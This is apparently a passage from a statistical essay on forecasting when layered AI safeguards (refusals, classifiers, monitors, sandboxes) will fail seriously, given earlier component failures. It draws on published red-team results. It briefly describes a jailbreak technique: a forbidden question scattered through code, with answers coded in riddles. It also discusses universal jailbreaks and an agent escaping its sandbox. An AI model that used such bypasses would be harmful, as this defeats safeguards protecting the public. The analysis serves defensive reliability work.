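Two of these three intervals missed, even though the method's assumptions all held exactly. The last failure had only about a 1.7% chance of coming that late or later. Misses within one group also tend to occur together, because a late 14th failure delays all the failures after it. Across all eight predictions from the 12th failure, two intervals missed, compared with an expected 0.8.

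Navarro and Buono checked the coverage by repeating the exercise on 100 fresh samples. The 90% interval for the second failure, predicted from the first, contained the true value 90 times. The interval for the 13th, predicted from the 12th, contained it 92 times. So the method works over many groups, but a developer with one group of deployments sees only one outcome and could easily abandon a sound method after a miss or trust a bad one after a hit.

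In the original sample, Navarro and Buono estimated the mean from the first 12 failures as 1.61, far above the true value of 1. With this estimate, the interval for the 20th failure ran from about 3.4 to 9.7, and all eight remaining values fell inside their intervals. The overestimate gave better predictions than the true mean because the lifetimes in this sample happened to be long.

The electronic components gave a more realistic test, because nobody knew their true distribution. Using the first 12 failures and an exponential distribution, Navarro and Buono predicted the other eight. All eight fell inside their 90% intervals, and four fell inside their 50% intervals, as expected. This is encouraging, but it is a single group of components, and developers hoping to prevent serious AI incidents would want predictions before 12 had occurred.

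Intervals can widen much faster with other distributions. In a simulated sample from the Pareto distribution above, the 12th failure came at 0.46, and the 90% interval for the 20th ran from 1.62 to 17.30. That interval contained the true value, 6.05, but was too wide to be much help.

### Choosing a single date

People often want one date instead of an interval. The median is one choice, and statisticians have proposed several others.

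Kaminsky and Rhodin (1985), in *Maximum likelihood prediction*, choose the future failure time and the unknown parameter together to maximize the joint likelihood of the observed record and the predicted value. For exponential lifetimes, the predicted time of the s-th failure among n units is x + S/(r + 1) × ln((n − r)/(n − s + 1)), where x is the time of the r-th and latest observed failure and S is the total running time of all units up to x. For the next failure, s is r + 1, so the logarithm is zero and the predicted time is x itself. This happens because the exponential density of the gap between failures is highest at zero.

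The best linear unbiased predictor is the weighted sum of the observed failure times that has the smallest expected squared error among those that are right on average. For exponential lifetimes, it adds the estimated average gaps between failures to x: x + (S/r) × (1/(n − r) + … + 1/(n − s + 1)).

For the hospitals, the three methods give these dates:

| Incident | Median | Maximum likelihood | Best linear unbiased |
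|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | Day 50 | Day 40 | Day 55 |
| 5th | Day 66 | Day 51 | Day 71 |
| 12th | Day 214 | Day 160 | Day 222 |
| 20th | Day 850 | Day 575 | Day 906 |

The maximum-likelihood dates are by far the earliest. If the mean were 252 days, the chance of all 20 copies failing by day 575 would be only about 12%.

The best predictor depends on how one measures error. *Comparisons among some predictors of exponential distributions using Pitman closeness* (Raqab, Ahmadi and Arabli, 2013) compares predictors by how often each lands nearer the true value than a rival. No prediction beats the median by this measure if the distribution is known. If the mean of 252 days is exact, the median date for the fourth incident would be nearer the actual date than the maximum-likelihood date 71% of the time, and nearer than the best linear unbiased date 57% of the time.

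Under squared error, the best predictor depends on which incident is being predicted. If the true mean is 252 days and the developer estimates it from a new set of three failures each time, the root-mean-square error for the fourth incident is 16.6 days for the median, 17.1 for the best linear unbiased predictor and 20.9 for maximum likelihood. For the 20th incident, maximum likelihood does best, with an error of 553 days, compared with 568 for the median and 592 for the best linear unbiased predictor. With so few failures, the estimated mean is sometimes far too high, and maximum likelihood then overshoots by less because it predicts earlier dates.

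Navarro and Buono compared the methods on their simulated sample. With the true mean, the median was closer than maximum likelihood for all eight remaining failures. With the estimated mean, it was closer for six of the eight, but the best linear unbiased predictor was closer than the median for four. One sample can't show which method is better in general, especially since the failures in this one came late, which favoured methods that predict later times.

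Barakat, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal prediction of future order statistics using conditional expectation under type II*, propose two formulas for predicting later failures when lifetimes follow any known continuous distribution. One adds up the average gaps between exponential failures and converts the sum to the distribution in question. The other uses the mean of the beta distribution. They simulated 1,000 samples of 100 lifetimes and predicted the last 50 failures from the 50th. For exponential lifetimes with a mean of 25, the 100th failure came at 128.4 on average. The first formula predicted 129.8 on average, and the second predicted 115.6.

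The first formula is clearly less biased here, but these averages don't show most of the error in any one forecast. Given the time of the 50th failure, the time of the 100th has a standard deviation of about 32, even when the distribution is known exactly. Similarly, the three dates for the hospitals' fourth incident differ by at most 15 days, while the interval covers 44. Navarro and Buono therefore recommend prediction intervals over single dates, and a developer deciding how soon to have a response team ready would benefit from using them.

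### When the group changes size

Some deployments leave a group without failing, because customers cancel or developers take them offline for inspection. *Predicting future failures in generalized order statistics and related models*, by Buono, Cramer and Navarro, extends the method to these cases.

They build W from the individual failures between the r-th and the s-th. Each failure multiplies R by U^(1/γ), where U is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and γ is a positive number that the analyst sets for that failure. In an ordinary group, γ is the number of copies still running, which is 17 for the fourth incident and 16 for the fifth. The product of these factors then has the same beta distribution as before. Other values of γ describe other situations, including a hazard that changes after each failure.

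Suppose five of the 17 remaining hospitals cancel their contracts on day 40, for reasons unrelated to safety. Then γ for the fourth incident is 12 instead of 17. The total time on test up to day 40 is still 755 days, so the estimated mean doesn't change. The median forecast moves from day 50 to day 55, and the end of the 90% interval from day 84 to day 103, because fewer copies are running. But if the hospitals cancelled because their staff had noticed near misses, the remaining 12 copies are probably safer than average, and even the later forecast is too early.

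Buono, Cramer and Navarro tested the extended method on 100 simulated samples of 20 lifetimes, with values of γ that fell by three at each failure. They used the true distribution to predict the 5th, 6th, 10th and 12th failures from the 4th. In each case, 13 to 15 of the 100 intervals missed, compared with an expected ten. Chance could explain the excess, since the number of misses in 100 samples typically varies by about three.

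## From component failures to the failure of the whole system

The hospitals' copies of the assistant ran separately, so the developer only had to count failures. For a service with several safeguards, the forecast also depends on which ones have broken, because only some combinations let a dangerous answer through. The method therefore needs an exact description of how the components combine.

### Describing a system by its parts

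OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several protections against dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trains the model to refuse them. It also uses what it calls a two-tiered system. A fast classifier scans every conversation for the two topics and sends whatever it flags to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers it classifies as too dangerous. The reasoning model checks only flagged conversations, so the system works only if both tiers work.

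A structure function expresses this in numbers. Write 1 for a component that works and 0 for one that has failed, and let x1 be the trained refusal, x2 the fast classifier and x3 the reasoning model. The structure function is then

max(x1, min(x2, x3)),

which equals 1 when the service is still protected and 0 when it is not. The minimum is 1 only if both tiers work, and the maximum is 1 if either the refusal or the pair does. Of the eight possible combinations, five leave the service protected. Putting failure times in place of the zeros and ones gives the time of the serious failure. If the refusal breaks at hour 40, the classifier at hour 90 and the reasoning model at hour 60, the pair lasts until hour 60 and so does the service.

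A minimal path set is a group of components that is enough to keep the system working, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This system has two such groups, the refusal alone and the two tiers together. The system works until every path has failed, and a path fails as soon as any of its components does. GPT-5.6's larger versions, Sol and Terra, have a second set of fast classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and a flag from either set triggers the reasoning model. These versions therefore have three minimal path sets: the refusal, the old classifiers with the reasoning model, and the new classifiers with the reasoning model.

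Both versions of the service are coherent systems, because repairing a component never lowers the structure function and every component affects whether the service works for at least one combination of the other components' states. Three components can form only five coherent structures, counting structures that differ only in their component labels as the same.

The structure also links the system's reliability to that of its parts. If the components are independent, the service survives to a given hour with probability 1 − (1 − R1)(1 − R2 × R3), where each R is one component's reliability at that hour. If every component has a mean lifetime of 100 hours, the service has about a 75% chance of lasting 50 hours, compared with 61% for one component alone. *Comparing the reliability of coherent systems with heterogeneous, dependent and distribution-free components* (2026) uses a more general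 "distortion function", which converts the components' failure probabilities into the system's and allows for components that differ from one another and whose failures are dependent. The paper ranks systems by reliability but does not predict when a particular system will fail after one of its parts has.

### From an early failure to a forecast

Theorem 3.1 of Navarro, Arriaza and Suárez-Llorens gives that prediction. It starts from the joint reliability, which is the probability that the first component fails after time t and the system fails after a later time y. For the service with a refusal and two tiers, and independent components that share the reliability function R, the calculation takes four steps. In these steps, u stands for R(t) and v for R(y).

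1. The service can reach y in two ways. The refusal may last until y while both tiers last at least until t, which has probability u²v. Or both tiers may last until y while the refusal lasts at least until t, which has probability uv². Each includes the case in which all three last until y, so one copy of v³ has to come off. The joint reliability is u²v + uv² − v³.

2. Differentiating with respect to u singles out the cases in which the first failure happens at t itself. This gives 2uv + v².

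3. The probability that no component has failed by t is u³, and its derivative is 3u². Dividing step 2 by this gives the probability that the service is still protected at y, given a first failure at t. With w = R(y)/R(t), the result is (2/3)w + (1/3)w².

4. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving gives w = 0.581 for the median. Setting it equal to 0.95 and 0.05 gives 0.962 and 0.072 for the ends of a 90% interval.

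The values of w hold for any lifetime distribution the components share, as the beta result did for groups. For exponential lifetimes with mean m, the conversion to dates used for the hospitals gives a median failure time of t + 0.543m and a 90% interval from t + 0.039m to t + 2.626m. If m is 100 hours and the first component breaks at t = 20 hours, the service has an even chance of failing by hour 74 and a 90% chance of failing between hours 24 and 283.

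For the chatbot's three parallel safeguards, the same steps give a conditional reliability of 2w − w². The median failure time is t + 1.228m, and the 90% interval runs from t + 0.253m to t + 3.676m. For a break at hour 20, the median is hour 143 and the interval runs from hour 45 to hour 388, as in the first example.

Navarro and colleagues simulated the system max(X1, min(X2, X3)) with a mean lifetime of 1. In their first case a component fails at 0.463, so the 50% interval should run from 0.683 to 1.594 and the 90% interval from 0.502 to 3.089. The preprint of their article gives different limits, which do not follow from its own formula. This does not affect the theorem, but anyone testing software against the preprint should recompute the example.

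### Which component broke

The two terms in (2/3)w + (1/3)w² cover the two cases for which component fails first. Two times in three, it is one of the tiers. The other tier is then useless, so the service depends on the refusal alone, which survives with probability w. One time in three, the refusal fails first, and the service then needs both tiers, which survive together with probability w².

The theorem averages over these cases because its only input is the time of the first failure. Testers who have just beaten a safeguard nearly always know which one it was, and can use that to make a more specific prediction. If the refusal broke at hour 20, the median is hour 55 and the 90% interval runs from hour 23 to hour 170. If either tier broke then, the median is hour 89 and the interval runs from hour 25 to hour 320. The averaged median, hour 74, is right only for someone who knows just the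 time of the break, as a reader of a short public incident report might.

The extra classifiers in Sol and Terra also delay the predicted failure of the whole system. If we treat them as a fourth component with the same distribution, the median time of system failure after a first component failure of unknown identity is t + 0.747m instead of t + 0.543m. If either set of classifiers fails first, the other can still call in the reasoning model, so that failure does less damage than it would with only one set.

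Suppose the three-safeguard chatbot loses a second safeguard at hour 75. The remaining one has an exponential lifetime, so the median moves to hour 144 and the 90% interval now runs from hour 80 to hour 375. The median is almost the same as in the forecast made at hour 20, because the second safeguard failed at about the time that forecast implied. The interval is 48 hours narrower, mostly because its early end moved later, which gives the developers some assurance that they have a few hours to act.

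In the service with two tiers, a second failure is fatal two times in three. If the service survives it, both tiers must have failed and only the refusal is left, so the forecast is the same as for the chatbot's last safeguard. The developers can't determine which of these has happened from the reliability calculation, so they have to look at the service.

### When the first failure may be the last

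Some components have no backup. Suppose a coding agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps it away from real systems, and two reviewers check its code before anyone uses it. If the sandbox fails, the agent can do serious damage at once. If one reviewer fails, the other still catches dangerous code. If X1 is the time when the sandbox fails, and X2 and X3 are the times when the reviewers fail, the first serious failure happens at min(X1, max(X2, X3)). When all three times have the same distribution, the first component failure has a 1/3 chance of being the serious failure.

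Navarro and colleagues work through an example with this probability, which changes the form of the forecast because the conditional reliability starts at 2/3 instead of 1. For the agent, the conditional reliability is (2/3)w². Someone who knows only that the first failure happened at time t should put a third of the probability on t itself, so any 90% interval with 5% in each tail has to begin there. The median is t + 0.144m, very soon after the first failure.

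Developers watching the agent would know whether it had escaped. If it hasn't, the first component to fail must have been a reviewer, and the sandbox and the remaining reviewer must both keep working. The conditional reliability becomes w², the median is t + 0.347m, and the 90% interval runs from t + 0.026m to t + 1.498m. It would be a mistake to give the first forecast to people who can see that the agent is still in its sandbox, but software that uses only failure times makes that mistake easy.

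The signature, which Coolen and Al-nefaiee use in their predictions, records the same information. It is (1/3, 2/3, 0) for the agent and (0, 2/3, 1/3) for the two-tier service. The first entry is the chance that the system will fail without warning, so it is worth checking before any other calculation.

These are the forecasts for all five three-component structures, with a mean lifetime of 100 hours and a first failure at hour 20:

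| The system works while | Chance that the first failure is the serious one | Median hour of serious failure | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components work | 1 | 20 | None |
| Component 1 and at least one other work | 1/3 | 55, if still working | 23 to 170 |
| At least two components work | 0 | 55 | 23 to 170 |
| Component 1 works, or both others do | 0 | 74 | 24 to 283 |
| At least one component works | 0 | 143 | 45 to 388 |

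Depending on the system's structure, a component failure at hour 20 can mean that the serious failure has already happened or that it is probably five days away. Developers who misunderstand that structure will forecast poorly even if they know the distribution of component failure times perfectly.

Operators can also use this kind of forecast to set a rule for when to intervene. *Risk times in mission-oriented systems*, by Arriaza Gómez, Navarro and Ortega Jiménez, studies two safety policies for a system that must last for a fixed mission. Under one policy, the system's reliability after the first component failure must stay above a set level until the mission ends. Suppose the chatbot must withstand a 100-hour attack and the level is 90%. After a first break, its conditional reliability stays above 90% for 38 hours, so a break before hour 62 violates the policy. For the service with two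 tiers, conditional reliability stays above 90% for only 8 hours, so a break before hour 92 violates the policy.

The other policy requires the system's chance of surviving past any given date to be higher after the first failure than it was at the start. This is possible because the first failure also shows that every component lasted until then. The chatbot satisfies the policy if its first break comes at hour 41 or later, so the break at hour 20 worsened its prospects, while a break at hour 60 would have improved them. A team that moved its forecast of system failure earlier after every broken safeguard would be wrong in the second case.

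### Safeguards in a row and safeguards side by side

All of this assumes that someone can work out the structure of a real system. Published descriptions often make this possible for the classifiers that AI companies place around their models. These descriptions also give some evidence on whether the structure predicts failures.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares several designs that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest had one classifier for what the user typed and another for what the model wrote. Either could block, so the two worked in parallel. The second design used a single "exchange" classifier, which read the answer together with the request. The next put two exchange classifiers in a row. The first used little compute and screened everything, and the second was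 more accurate and examined only what the first flagged.

If the components are identical and independent, the parallel pair has a theoretical median lifetime of 1.228m, compared with 0.693m for the single classifier and 0.347m for the two components in a row. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each design and counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

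| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a row | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The two old classifiers, which worked in parallel, did worst, and adding a component in series did no visible harm. Attackers had found ways to exploit the fact that one old classifier saw only the input and the other only the output. They scattered a forbidden question through a computer program so that the input looked harmless, then had the model answer in riddles or code words that meant nothing without the question. A single classifier that sees both the input and the output is a better component than either of the old ones, and in this case the quality of the components mattered more than how they were arranged.

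The cascade probably held up because of how its designers tuned it. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sends about 10% of traffic to the second stage. When the first stage rarely misses an attack, the pair is about as strong as the second stage alone. The comparison is limited because two and five vulnerabilities are small counts, the cascade used newer models, and its attackers faced different questions and payments. Still, it gives good reason to distrust a forecast that accounts for a system's structure but assumes its components are equally strong.

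Consecutive stages also accumulate exposure at different rates. The second stage examines a tenth of the traffic, so a million conversations test it only about 100,000 times. An analyst who measures both stages' time to failure in total conversations will overestimate the second stage's durability.

A structure function of zeros and ones also leaves out the different ways a stage can fail. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) presents a chain of three filters, running from simple pattern matching to a large model. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it, or escalate it to the next. When the middle stage has low confidence, it escalates the prompt to the strongest filter for a decision, but a harmful prompt that it wrongly allows with high confidence never reaches that filter.

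A crash can break the condition that repairing a component never makes the system worse. Suppose the middle stage crashes and escalates everything. The chain becomes slower and more expensive, but it may stop attacks that the working stage would have allowed. Repairing the stage would let those attacks through again. Developers can keep the system coherent by counting only a wrong "allow" as a failure of that stage and treating crashes as a source of delay and expense. If a log of "component failures" includes crashes, the theorem will be applied to the wrong events.

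### How the meaning of failure changes the structure

The system's structure depends on what counts as a serious failure as much as on the engineering. OpenAI layers trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Offline detection happens after the model has answered, so it can't prevent a serious failure that consists of a single harmful answer, and a coherent description of the system has to leave it out. But if the serious failure is a completed week-long cyberattack, detecting and banning the account on day two can prevent it, so offline detection becomes a component.

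For cyberattacks, OpenAI assumes that useful help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so it worries more about bypasses that work everywhere than about one that works once. This makes sense because an attack that needs 50 answers, each with an independent 90% chance of getting through, succeeds only about 0.5% of the time. The steps work like parallel components, since the safeguards must fail at every one before the attack succeeds. A few harmful answers would then count as the early failures that the method needs.

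OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of adaptive attacks in which a model given n attacks passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This makes the test a series system with n components, which fails as soon as one component does. If a model has a 99.9% chance of resisting each attack and the attacks are independent, it has a 37% chance of resisting all of 1,000 attacks.

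When a failure is as serious as giving an answer that materially helps someone build a weapon, even one success among all attackers is too many, so there are no earlier successes from which to predict it. The method can then use only what happens within a single attempt, where a request may get past one safeguard and be stopped by another. If the system has only one safeguard, the method cannot predict the failure, and the developers need another kind of evidence.

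### A safeguard that has been passed once

The theorem assumes that a failed component stops working for good. That is true of a burnt-out part, but a filter that has let one bad request through is still running and may well stop the next one, or even the same one if it is sent again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this kind of variation in models' refusals by repeating each prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element in a model's output. Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and 12% to 24% did at a common setting with more randomness. Some of the switches came from the automatic judge that labelled the answers, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model at the less random setting.

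Treating a single miss as a component failure can make a forecast far too early. Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, and each independently misses one harmful request in 1,000. Each safeguard's mean time to first miss is then 1,000 harmful requests, and the formula for a parallel system gives a median time to serious failure of 1,578 harmful requests. But the chatbot gives a harmful answer only when all three safeguards miss the same request, which happens once in a billion harmful requests. The true median is therefore about 693 million, more than 400,000 times the forecast.

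The misses are still useful in that situation, as evidence about a rate. A developer could estimate each safeguard's miss rate, work out the chance that one request passes all of them, and convert it into a waiting time. That is a different calculation from Theorem 3.1, and it doesn't need anything to have broken for good. It does depend heavily on the safeguards missing different requests. OpenAI reports how much dangerous material its monitoring system flagged in a deliberately difficult test set:

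| | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks raised a flag, independent checks would have missed 1.3% of the biology cases and 5.1% of the cybersecurity cases. The system missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many. In cybersecurity, checking both the prompt and the answer caught less than one percentage point more of the cases than checking the answer alone, so a component can matter in the structure function and still contribute very little.

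### Bypasses that can be reused

A safeguard is most like a burnt-out component when attackers have found a reusable way past it. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently gets past a model's safeguards on most of the target questions in a field. Once an attacker has one, the safeguard offers little protection against that attacker until the developers repair it. The number of hours of attack needed to find a universal jailbreak is a failure time in the theorem's sense.

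Their tests produced a few such times. Attackers found four strategies that got past the old pair of classifiers and drew answers to all eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. These took 27 hours on average, by the attackers' own account. They found one such strategy against the single exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The final production system adds a detector that reads the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on that system, no strategy drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

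Even a reusable bypass may only partly break a system. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Under the best of these attacks, a model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. Whether a system with a 10% success rate counts as broken depends on the threshold its developers have set. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, and the attack's success rate fell to zero.

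Such repairs are routine. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests that check the newer GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The theorem assumes no repairs, so its forecast no longer holds after each one.

The larger difficulty is that testers mostly record the time when the whole system fails, but the theorem needs an earlier time to predict that one. All the times above are for a complete set of classifiers, because the testers were trying to beat the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had the same goal when it tested GPT-5.6. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, though it had more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have. When one strategy defeats all the components together, the only time recorded is that of the system failure.

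Testers could record when each layer first fails without much extra work. During the tests of GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see the classifiers' verdicts while they worked, along with the second-tier monitor's reasoning. With that information, a tester can see when a phrasing gets past the classifier but not the model's refusals, or past the refusals but not the monitor. Testers could log the hour at which a reusable trick first got past each layer, then continue until the whole system failed. This would pair each layer's failure time with the whole system's for the same version. With a few dozen pairs, developers could check whether serious failures fall inside the predicted intervals as often as they should.

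## Intervals when the failure-time distribution is unknown

The forecasts for the chatbot and the hospitals assumed that the distribution of failure times was known, or treated an estimate of it as exact. Developers of a new AI system will rarely know this distribution. They can assume a family, such as the exponential, and estimate its mean from the early failures. If they have records of many past systems, they can estimate the quantiles without assuming a family. They can also correct a rough forecasting rule on held-out data until its intervals have the right coverage.

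### Plugging in an estimate

A plug-in interval uses an estimated mean in a formula derived for a known mean. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) explain in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* that such an interval usually misses its stated coverage because it ignores the error in the estimate.

Navarro and colleagues measured the shortfall for systems structured like the service with a refusal and two tiers. They simulated a number of these systems with exponentially distributed component lifetimes and recorded the first component failure in each. The first of three failures comes, on average, at a third of a component's mean lifetime, so they estimated the mean by tripling the average first failure time. They then counted how often the systems failed inside the resulting intervals, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

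| Systems used to estimate the mean | Coverage of "50%" intervals | Coverage of "90%" intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 85.9% |
| 10 | 48.1% | 87.9% |
| 25 | 49.4% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 49.9% | 89.7% |

Nearly all the extra misses are late failures. With one system, about 24% of failures come after the interval ends and 5% come before it starts. Both figures should be 5%. The start of the interval lies close to the first component failure whatever the mean is, but the end moves in proportion to the estimated mean. An unusually early first failure therefore gives an interval that ends much too soon.

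Doubling the number of systems from five to ten roughly halves the shortfall, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1. This agrees with the general result, reported by Tian and colleagues, that under certain conditions the coverage error of a plug-in interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size.

Navarro and Buono ran a similar test on groups of 20 units, estimating the parameter from the first 12 failures. These are the numbers of nominal 90% intervals, out of 10,000, that contained the true value:

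| Failure predicted | Exponential lifetimes | Pareto lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 8,869 | 8,812 |
| 14th | 8,705 | 8,711 |
| 20th | 8,309 | 8,373 |

The shortfall is larger for the 20th failure because an error in the estimated mean matters more over a longer wait. The two columns differ only by chance. If a lifetime X has this Pareto distribution, then log(1 + X) is exponential, so the two problems are the same except for the scale on which lifetimes are measured.

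### Exact intervals for exponential lifetimes

If the lifetimes are exponential, the developer can account exactly for the error in the estimated mean. In the earlier example of 20 hospitals, incidents occurred on days 10, 25 and 40, giving a total time on test of 755 days and an estimated mean of 252 days. The wait for the fourth incident is G days.

1. With 17 copies running, G has a mean of μ/17, where μ is the true mean lifetime. So 17G is exponential with mean μ.

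2. The estimate, 755/3, comes from three failures. Over repeated groups, estimates made this way average μ, and they are independent of G.

3. Divide 17G by the estimate. Both are proportional to μ, so μ cancels, and the ratio has the same distribution whatever μ is. Statisticians call such a quantity pivotal. This one follows the F distribution with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, two for each failure involved (one future, three past).

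4. The chance that the ratio exceeds a value f is (1 + f/3)^(−3). Setting this to 0.95 and 0.05 gives f = 0.052 and f = 5.143. One unit of f is 252/17, or 14.8 days, so the 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 76 days after day 40.

The fourth incident should therefore come between day 41 and day 116. The plug-in calculation replaces (1 + f/3)^(−3) with e^(−f), which falls much faster, so its interval ends at day 84. The chance that the fourth incident comes after day 84 is 12.5% instead of 5%, so the plug-in interval's true coverage is about 82.5%.

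The same method works for the fifth incident and for the chatbot with three safeguards, if the break at hour 20 is the only evidence about the mean:

| Forecast | Plug-in 90% interval | Its true coverage | Exact 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hospital incident | Day 41 to 84 | 82.5% | Day 41 to 116 |
| Fifth hospital incident | Day 45 to 112 | 77.7% | Day 45 to 178 |
| Chatbot's serious failure | Hour 35 to 241 | 62.4% | Hour 32 to 1,750 |

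The early ends barely change, so a plug-in interval is good enough for deciding how soon to have a response team ready. But it's a poor guide to whether a quiet period means the assistant has become safer, because one group in eight would reach day 85 without a fourth incident even if nothing had changed. For the chatbot, one broken safeguard provides so little information about the mean that the exact interval runs past ten weeks of continuous attack.

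Lawless published exact intervals for exponential failures in 1971. *Exact prediction intervals for exponential distributions based on doubly Type-II censored samples*, by Lin and Balakrishnan, uses a different algorithm that also handles records with the earliest failures missing. When only the later failures are missing, as with the hospitals, its results match Lawless's.

A Bayesian calculation can give the same interval. It averages the forecast over all values of μ, weighted by how well each fits the record, instead of using a single estimate. With a prior that treats every order of magnitude of μ as equally likely, the chance of waiting more than G days for the fourth incident is (1 + 17G/755)^(−3), which is the formula in step 4. Asgharzadeh and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach to regions that cover several later failures together, such as the next one and the last one. The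 hospitals' developer could use a joint region for the fourth and fifth incidents, since two separate 90% intervals don't have a 90% chance of both being right.

The averaged forecast is also better as a whole distribution. Lawless and Fredette (2005), in *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, build forecasts from pivotal quantities and show that, under certain conditions, these forecasts are closer on average to the true distribution than plug-in forecasts.

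### Correcting the interval by simulation

Most families of distributions have no formula as convenient as the one in step 4. Tian and colleagues describe a general correction, the calibration bootstrap, which uses simulation to find out how far the plug-in forecast goes wrong. For the fourth hospital incident it works like this:

1. Simulate 20 copies with a mean lifetime of 252 days and keep the first three failures.
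2. Estimate the mean from those three, as if the true one were unknown.
3. Simulate the fourth failure with the mean of 252 days.
4. Record the probability that the forecast from step 2 gave to a failure by that time.

After thousands of repetitions, 95% of the recorded probabilities lie below 0.994. The developer should therefore use the 99.4% quantile of the plug-in forecast as an upper end that holds 95% of the time. This is day 116, the same as the exact answer. *Statistical Prediction Based on Censored Life Data* reports that this kind of calibration gives exactly the stated coverage whenever a pivotal method exists, and otherwise approximates it very accurately in large samples. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) proves that a simulated interval has exact coverage when lifetimes are exponential above an unknown minimum.

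*Predicting the Number of Future Events* shows that the plug-in method fails even in very large samples when the goal is to predict how many more units of the same group will fail. Suppose 400 copies in a huge fleet failed last year and nothing about the copies or their use has changed. The plug-in method treats 400 as the true yearly average, which gives a 90% interval of 367 to 433 for next year. But last year's count has as much chance variation as next year's, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times what the method assumes. The interval's true coverage is about 76%, and it would still be about 76% with 40,000 failures. Allowing for chance variation in both years widens the interval to about 353 to 447.

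### When the assumed family is wrong

An exact interval has its stated coverage only if the assumed family of failure-time distributions is correct. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) calls the exponential assumption "very special and highly restrictive" and discourages it except where it has good physical, empirical and practical support. The assumption has little such support so far for AI safeguards.

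The Weibull family shows how much depends on this. It adds a shape parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall with age, and a shape of 1 gives the exponential distribution. For any fixed shape, raising each failure time to the power of the shape makes the times exponential, so the method for the fourth hospital incident still works:

| Hazard | Shape | Exact 90% interval for the fourth incident |
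|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to age | 2 | Day 40 to 68 |
| Constant | 1 | Day 41 to 116 |
| Falls with age | 0.5 | Day 42 to 347 |

We can't tell from incidents on days 10, 25 and 40 which row is right. A shape of 2 makes those incidents 1.3 times as probable as a constant hazard does, and 4.5 times as probable as a shape of 0.5 does. The choice of family moves the end of the interval by more than nine months, far more than the correction for an estimated mean does.

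Even 12 failures may be too few to identify the failure-time distribution. Navarro and Buono fitted exponential and Pareto distributions to the first 12 lifetimes of their 20 electronic components. A test on those 12 could not reject the exponential family (p = 0.20) and gave only weak evidence against the Pareto family (p = 0.07). The Pareto model's median prediction for the next failure was 2.30, closer to the actual 2.38 than the exponential model's 2.14. But four of the eight remaining lifetimes fell outside the Pareto model's 90% intervals, compared with none for the exponential model. With all 20 lifetimes, the test decisively rejected the Pareto family (p = 0.0002), but no failures remained to predict.

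### Learning the quantiles from past systems

With records of many similar systems, developers don't have to assume a family. For each past system they need the time of the first component failure and the time of the serious failure. Quantile regression then fits a line for each quantile, such as

q = a + b × (time of first failure),

where q is the predicted quantile of the time of serious failure.

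Ordinary regression fits a and b by minimizing squared errors, which gives a line through the average. Quantile regression instead minimizes the check loss, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile q at level τ and a serious failure at time y, the loss is τ × (y − q) if the failure comes after q and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it comes before. At τ = 0.95, a failure ten days after the line has a loss of 9.5, and one ten days before it has a loss of 0.5. Raising the line by a day lowers the total loss by 0.95 for every system above it and adds 0.05 for every system below it. These changes balance when 95% of the systems are below the line, so the fitted line is the 95% quantile.

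Estimates of the upper quantiles are unstable because they depend on few systems. Navarro and colleagues fitted lines to 100 simulated systems and got good estimates except at the 95% level, where only about five points lie above the line and a few extreme values strongly affected it. In the simple case of 100 exponential lifetimes averaging 100 hours, theory gives a standard error of about 2 hours for the 5% quantile (5 hours), 10 hours for the median (69 hours) and 44 hours for the 95% quantile (300 hours). Halving the error for the 95% quantile would take 400 systems.

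Censoring makes the upper quantiles harder to estimate. *Quantile calculus and censored regression* (2010) tests several methods on simulated data in which about 32% of the times were censored, and reports results only for quantiles from 10% to 70%. Higher quantiles would mostly describe unobserved failures. In the hospital example, 17 of the 20 copies were still running on day 40, so the record has no direct information about any quantile above 15%.

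If the past systems and the new one are interchangeable, developers need times to serious failure from at least 19 past systems for the range of those times to have 90% coverage. With 19 recorded times, the new system's time is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the shortest and a 1 in 20 chance of being the longest, which leaves a 90% chance that it falls within the range. This holds for any continuous distribution, but all 19 systems must have failed seriously, and the developers must have watched each one until it did.

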